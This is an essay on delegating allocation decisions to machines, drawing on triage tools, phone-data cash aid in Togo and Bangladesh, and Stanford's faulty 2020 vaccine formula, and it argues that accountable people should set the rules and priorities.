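If a model only predicts whether a patient will survive, people still set the policy for allocating care, even if doctors rely heavily on the model. How much ethical judgement a hospital hands over depends on the job it gives the machine. The same is true of a government distributing aid or a grid operator cutting off power.

### Six roles for a machine

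The table uses a hospital that is short of ventilators as the example.

| Role | What the machine does | How much weighing it does |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating outcomes | Predicts each patient's chance of survival with and without a ventilator | Very little, if people choose which outcome to predict |
| Applying an adopted protocol | Calculates each patient's priority under the hospital's rule | Little, unless the rule is vague |
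| Recommending | Suggests Ben to a doctor, who can refuse | Little under a precise rule, a great deal without one |
| Deciding | Assigns the ventilator to Ben | The same as for recommending, but nobody has to agree |
| Drafting the protocol | Proposes a rule before the epidemic | A great deal, but people can examine and change it |
| Auditing | Checks past decisions | Little if it checks whether staff followed the rule, a great deal if it judges whether the rule was fair |

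Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, tested a model that predicts which emergency patients will need admission but does not allocate beds. The test used nearly 50,000 visits to seven hospitals, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*. Adding the predictions of more than 500 nurses did not make the model significantly more accurate. If 20 patients are predicted to need beds tonight and only 15 beds are free, a manager still has to decide who gets them.

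A system that only recommends can have as much to weigh as one that decides. INFORMS's *Digital First Responder* (2026) describes a prototype language model that reads patients' medical histories and recommends how urgently to treat them, for instance after an earthquake. In one imagined case, a 69-year-old man has a small cut on his head and is walking around helping others. START would tag him green, but he takes a blood thinner and may be bleeding inside his skull. On 100 textbook cases, the prototype chose the right level 56 times, close to the 59% that the article cites for people. It rated only two patients as less urgent than they were, so it must have rated the other 42 as more urgent.

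The designers intended this caution, and it suits a quiet hospital. But after an earthquake, an unnecessary scan may keep another patient from using the only available scanner.

### Eight decisions compared

The entries below describe typical cases, and local circumstances can change any of them.

| Decision | Estimating or weighing? | Time available | Can it be reversed? | Is there an accepted protocol? |
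|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care beds | Both, with hard weighing when patients' prospects are similar | Minutes to hours | Rarely, because the patient who waits may die | In some places, but protocols differ |
| Mass-casualty and military triage | Mostly estimating when sorting casualties, more weighing when choosing between two red ones | Often under a minute each | Only while the casualty is alive | Yes for sorting, less often for the last ambulance |
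| Ambulance dispatch | Mostly estimating, until calls outnumber ambulances | Seconds to minutes | Partly, because a dispatcher can divert a crew but not recover lost time | Usually for normal demand |
| Vaccine priority | Much weighing, for example of deaths against infections | Weeks to months | For later doses only | Often advisory |
| Disaster aid | Mostly estimating, once someone has set the aim | Days to weeks | Often, if money remains for people who were missed | Sometimes |
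| Evacuation | Mostly estimating, with weighing over scarce transport | Hours to days | Not once the fire or flood arrives | Often for areas, less often for individuals |
| Power cuts | Both, but engineers can do the weighing beforehand | Seconds to hours | Yes for most homes, not for someone who dies when a home ventilator stops | Usually |
| A company or government choosing among workers, customers, creditors and the public | Mostly weighing | Days to months | Often not | Only in part, such as insolvency law for creditors |

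Shortage of time is a good reason to use a machine, but it also means that people need to weigh the competing needs in advance. Power grids already work this way. When demand suddenly exceeds supply, automatic relays disconnect blocks of customers faster than any person could. Engineers choose the blocks beforehand and try to spare hospitals, but their lists can be wrong. During a winter storm in February 2021, power cuts in Texas made the shortage worse by hitting some of the gas facilities that supplied the state's power stations. The facilities' owners had not registered them as critical.

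Evacuation decisions depend on the danger of moving people as well as on where a fire or flood will go. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, dozens of hospital and nursing-home patients died during or soon after evacuation. A model that estimated only their exposure to radiation would have left out the risk of moving them.

### A triage tool in three emergency departments

TriageGO, a system that recommends how urgently patients need care, has been running in American hospitals for several years. When a patient arrives, it uses details such as age, vital signs and the main complaint to predict three risks: intensive care or death in hospital, emergency surgery, and admission. It then recommends an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5, with a short explanation, and the nurse decides whether to follow the recommendation. According to *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026), the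 two most serious risks trigger level 1 or 2 when they pass certain thresholds, while the chance of admission guides the choice among the other levels.

Setting those thresholds means weighing missed patients against patients given a level they don't need. Suppose a hospital recommends level 2 for anyone with at least a 5% risk of intensive care or death. By the formula for emergency referrals, this implies that missing a patient who needs level 2 is 19 times as bad as giving it to someone who doesn't (0.95 / 0.05 = 19). A nurse who sees only the recommended level may not know that someone chose this weighting.

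Taylor and colleagues studied three emergency departments in one health system before and after they adopted the tool, between May 2021 and April 2023. The share of patients in the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, so more patients could use faster treatment areas. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and the researchers attributed about 16 of those 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other changes. The departments also handled 9.6% more visits.

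A before-and-after comparison during the pandemic can't fully separate the tool's effect from changes in who came to hospital. Faster care also isn't evidence of a fairer order, or of good outcomes for the patients moved to lower levels. The departments took in $15.4 million more after adopting the tool, so a hospital has a financial reason to like thresholds that move patients through quickly. (At least one author of the 2026 paper, which examines the finances, works for Danaher, a medical diagnostics company.)

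The tool was easing ordinary crowding. If an explosion brought in 40 level 2 patients and only ten rooms were free, the tool's levels alone wouldn't determine who got them. RAND's *Using AI to support triage and navigation in the NHS* notes that parts of Britain's health service have also begun to use AI in triage, but little is known about how well it works.

### Pandemic cash aid in Togo

In Togo, a machine had a larger role and determined who was eligible for money. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, the government had no register of household incomes. It launched a cash programme called Novissi, used voter records to identify informal workers in and around the capital, and paid them first. When it extended the programme to the countryside later that year, it could afford to pay only 29% of people in the areas it had chosen.

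The government made the main judgement when it chose to pay the poorest people in the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative districts. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how two models helped to find those people. One estimated each area's wealth from satellite images. The other learned from a survey of 8,915 phone subscribers which patterns of phone use were associated with poverty, and then used those patterns to estimate how poor each subscriber was. People applied by phone, and those below the cut-off received the money on their phones.

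The researchers used the survey to compare how many of the poorest 29% each method would have missed in those cantons.

| Method | Share of the poorest missed |
|---|---|
| Machine learning on phone records | 53% |
| Choosing the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% |
| Choosing the poorest cantons | 67% |
| Choosing people who spent least on calls and texts | 68% |
| Choosing at random | 70% |
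| The programme's original occupation rule | 78% |

The occupation rule did worse than chance by this measure, but it was meant to help people who couldn't work because of the lockdown. The phone model was the best of these methods and still missed more than half of its target group. That figure is approximate because the survey measured poverty with a proxy that captured only about 48% of the variation in household consumption.

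Registration excluded people too. About 40% of those eligible tried to apply, and 72% of the attempts succeeded. If these hurdles affected everyone equally and were unrelated to the model's errors, about 29 of every 100 of the poorest people would have registered, and the model would have accepted 14 of them. A perfect model would have accepted all 29, but the other 71 would still have received nothing.

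Aiken and colleagues also checked whether the model ranked particular groups wrongly, and found no systematic disadvantage for women or any ethnic group. But the check covered only households with phone records. In rural areas, 33% of women owned a phone, compared with 71% of men, so the programme could still have been harder for women to enter even if the model ranked phone users fairly.

### What followed Togo

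The rural programme enrolled about 138,500 people, according to *Using machine learning and mobile phone data*, a summary from J-PAL, a network of poverty researchers. A randomised trial found that the payments slightly improved food security (by 0.064 standard deviations) and mental health (by 0.072). J-PAL's *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys* reports that the researchers also tried to measure these benefits from phone records, but a model trained on data from before the programme detected no meaningful benefit. Phone records may therefore be a poor way to check whether aid worked, even when they are good enough to choose who receives it.

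*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) later compared phone records with slower methods in a programme in southern Bangladesh that could pay 21% of households. A detailed household survey identified 52% of the poorest households, phone records 32%, and meetings at which neighbours ranked each other 26%. Random choice would have identified 21%. Phone records can still do more good when there are many households to screen and little money for each, because a survey would use up too much of the aid budget.

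The study may also have underrated the neighbours' ranking. It counted a method as accurate if it found the households that consumed least, so a community with a different idea of need would score badly even if it followed that idea perfectly. The neighbours were more likely than the phone model to choose widows and widowers, perhaps because they knew about hardships that don't show up in spending, or because they thought widows deserved priority.

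GiveDirectly, the charity that helped fund Togo's rural payments, has since used phone data to find people who had fled fighting in the Democratic Republic of Congo. According to GiveDirectly's (2026) summary of an outside evaluation, the fastest payments arrived six days after a family had fled, and 91% of recipients said they had recently been displaced. That figure indicates that little of the money went to the wrong people, but it does not measure how many displaced people the system missed. Some families without a SIM card in their own name waited weeks while staff confirmed who they were.

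Such speed depends on preparation. GiveDirectly's *Five things we've learned using mobile data and AI/ML* (2025) estimates that a phone-based system takes 6 to 18 months to set up, compared with 4 to 6 months for its usual in-person programmes. A government that starts only when a flood hits may do better with a survey. The charity also found the method hard to explain to recipients, which matters when a refusal has to be justified. A family refused aid because its phone use resembles that of richer people can't easily check or dispute the reason.

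Togo has since had time to use other methods. The World Economic Forum's *How Togo is charting its digital inclusion journey through innovative solutions* (2023) described plans for a social register that would use AI to keep assessing households' needs. But for the national cash programme that began in December 2025, officials chose households from census data and verified them in more than 1,700 villages, according to Togo First's *After Lomé Launch, Togo Expands Cash Transfers Nationwide* (2025).

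### Stanford's vaccine rule

In December 2020, Stanford's hospital used a formula to decide which staff would get its first 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. The list included some senior doctors who were working from home, but only seven of the hospital's 1,300 residents and fellows, the doctors in training who were treating COVID-19 patients. Managers blamed the algorithm, but it applied a rule that people had written and involved no machine learning (Ross and Brodwin, 2020, *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*).

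Stanford's vaccine formula assigned points based on age, features of an employee's job and department, and public health guidelines. Employees got age points if they were 65 or older, or 25 or younger, so a 29-year-old resident got none. Residents also had no assigned "location" to enter in the calculation, according to an email described in Talking Points Memo's *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents*.

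The rule seems to have made errors in both estimating risks and weighing them. It used job titles to estimate exposure, although a 68-year-old doctor who normally worked on a ward might now see patients only by video. Experts also told Ross and Brodwin that the rule seemed to favour preventing deaths over preventing infections. That is a defensible aim, but it favours older staff, and the hospital should have chosen it openly. Better exposure data would have corrected the estimate for the doctor at home, but the hospital would still have had to decide how much a young resident's high risk of infection should count against an older colleague's higher risk of death.

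A simple trial would have exposed the problem. Andrew Beam, an epidemiologist at Harvard, suggested that the hospital could have collected employees' ages, jobs and levels of training and checked who ranked highest. Human oversight also failed, even though there were three days to act before vaccinations began on Friday 18 December. The chief residents wrote that hospital leaders had admitted the error on the Tuesday but went ahead anyway, as BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) reports.

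After a protest that Friday, the hospital abandoned the rule. GovTech's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line* quotes a doctor who described what followed as a first-come, first-served "free-for-all". A new committee then gave priority to staff in clinical settings, including cleaners. The University of California, San Francisco, had started from a similar idea. Its doctors, administrators and ethicists put everyone who worked in the riskiest areas in one group, and assigned at least some appointments by lottery. A computer could also apply this rule, but the people who wrote it had asked who was actually near infected patients.

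### Two cases worked through

Suppose a river floods a district of 60,000 households. The government has money to pay 20,000 of them now and expects to pay more in two months. It has publicly chosen to help the poorest first, and it built and tested a phone-based system the year before. Should it let the system choose the first recipients without a person confirming each one?

The government has already set the aim, so the task is mostly estimation. Time is short because families need food this week. A household that the system misses can appeal or get money in the second round. The government has also adopted a protocol, made up of the published aim and a cut-off. In the nationwide comparison for Togo, the phone model found 50% of the poorest, and a well-calibrated household survey would have found 63%. At those rates, the system would reach 10,000 of the 20,000 poorest households immediately,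 and a survey would reach 12,600 some months later. Delegating the first round to the system looks defensible, with a survey afterward to find the households it missed.

Several facts would reverse this judgement. If there were no money for a second round, the 10,000 missed households would have no remedy. If the model were 18 months old, it could have lost nearly all its advantage over choosing poor areas, as happened in the tests for Togo. The judgement would also change if the flood had knocked out the phone network, or if the government had never decided between helping the poorest and helping those who lost most, who can be different people, because the model would then determine that choice by default.

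Suppose a chemical company has $30 million left after an explosion and faces $80 million in claims: $10 million in wages, $15 million owed to customers who paid in advance, $40 million owed to banks, and $15 million to stop a leak that may reach a town's wells. An AI system with access to the company's accounts could divide the money in seconds.

A model could also forecast when the leak will reach the wells and whether the company would survive if it paid the banks late, but those forecasts don't determine how to weigh a worker's rent against the town's water. The wages are due on Friday, so directors, regulators and a court have a few days to act. Money that workers have spent is hard to recover, and a polluted well may be unusable for years. Insolvency law may rank many of the claims, but it may not settle what the directors should do before the company is formally insolvent. The townspeople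 also have no say in how the company configures its software. The system should estimate the consequences of each option and leave the choice to people who are accountable for it.

Delegation would be easier to defend if the law required the company to stop the leak first and fixed the order of every other payment, because the machine would then be applying a protocol. It would also be defensible for an automatic system to close a valve, even if this cost the banks a great deal, when the leak would otherwise reach the wells in ten minutes, before the directors could meet.

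### Why drafting may matter most

In both cases, the answer depends largely on what people decided beforehand. A doctor who misjudges one patient harms that patient and perhaps one other, whereas a mistake in a protocol affects every patient it covers. For example, the difference between age bands and New York's bands in the Rochester simulation would amount to 160 lives among 10,000 patients in a similar shortage. A committee has months to debate whether to accept that difference, far longer than a doctor on a night shift has.

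People can lose sight of good principles when they turn them into rules. The expert committee that advised on American vaccine priorities adopted the principles of maximising benefits, promoting justice and reducing health inequities. Parker, Persad and Peek (2022), in *Errors in Converting Principles to Protocols*, argue that the committee's recommendations contradicted these principles. For example, they say the first phase included health workers too broadly. In the next phase, the committee used an age of at least 75 as its only sign of a high risk of death, and it did not recommend directing doses to particular places. They think more careful work might have saved lives. As *Public Perspectives on COVID-19 Vaccine Prioritization* notes, the recommendations were also not binding and states often departed from them, so where people lived strongly affected their access.

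A machine could help a committee find such contradictions. It could apply a draft rule to last year's patients or the current staff list, report who would lose, and search for cases where the result conflicts with the committee's stated aims. Even a simple program run on Stanford's staff list would have shown that the rule selected only seven of 1,300 residents. A language model could also write the strongest objection for each group that a draft puts last. The committee can reject any of this with little harm, because no patient is waiting.

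Drafting is also where a machine could have the most influence over values. Committee members may accept a fluent draft as readily as radiologists accept a suggested rating. If many hospitals started from one model's draft, they might all treat a patient's drinking as more important than age when allocating kidneys, as some models did, without anyone having argued for it. A committee can reduce this risk by writing down its own priorities first and asking several models to criticise them.

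The committee also needs to include people who know the work affected by its decisions. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm* reports that, according to a resident, trainees, programme directors and department chairs had no part in Stanford's decision. Residents could easily have told the algorithm's designers that they had no fixed location. A regulating doctor made a similar complaint about Core-MG.

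The people who write an allocation rule can prepare for an unexpected disease by stating which findings would trigger a review of the rule, such as a week in which far more patients die than it predicted. They can also name the people who must meet that night to change it.
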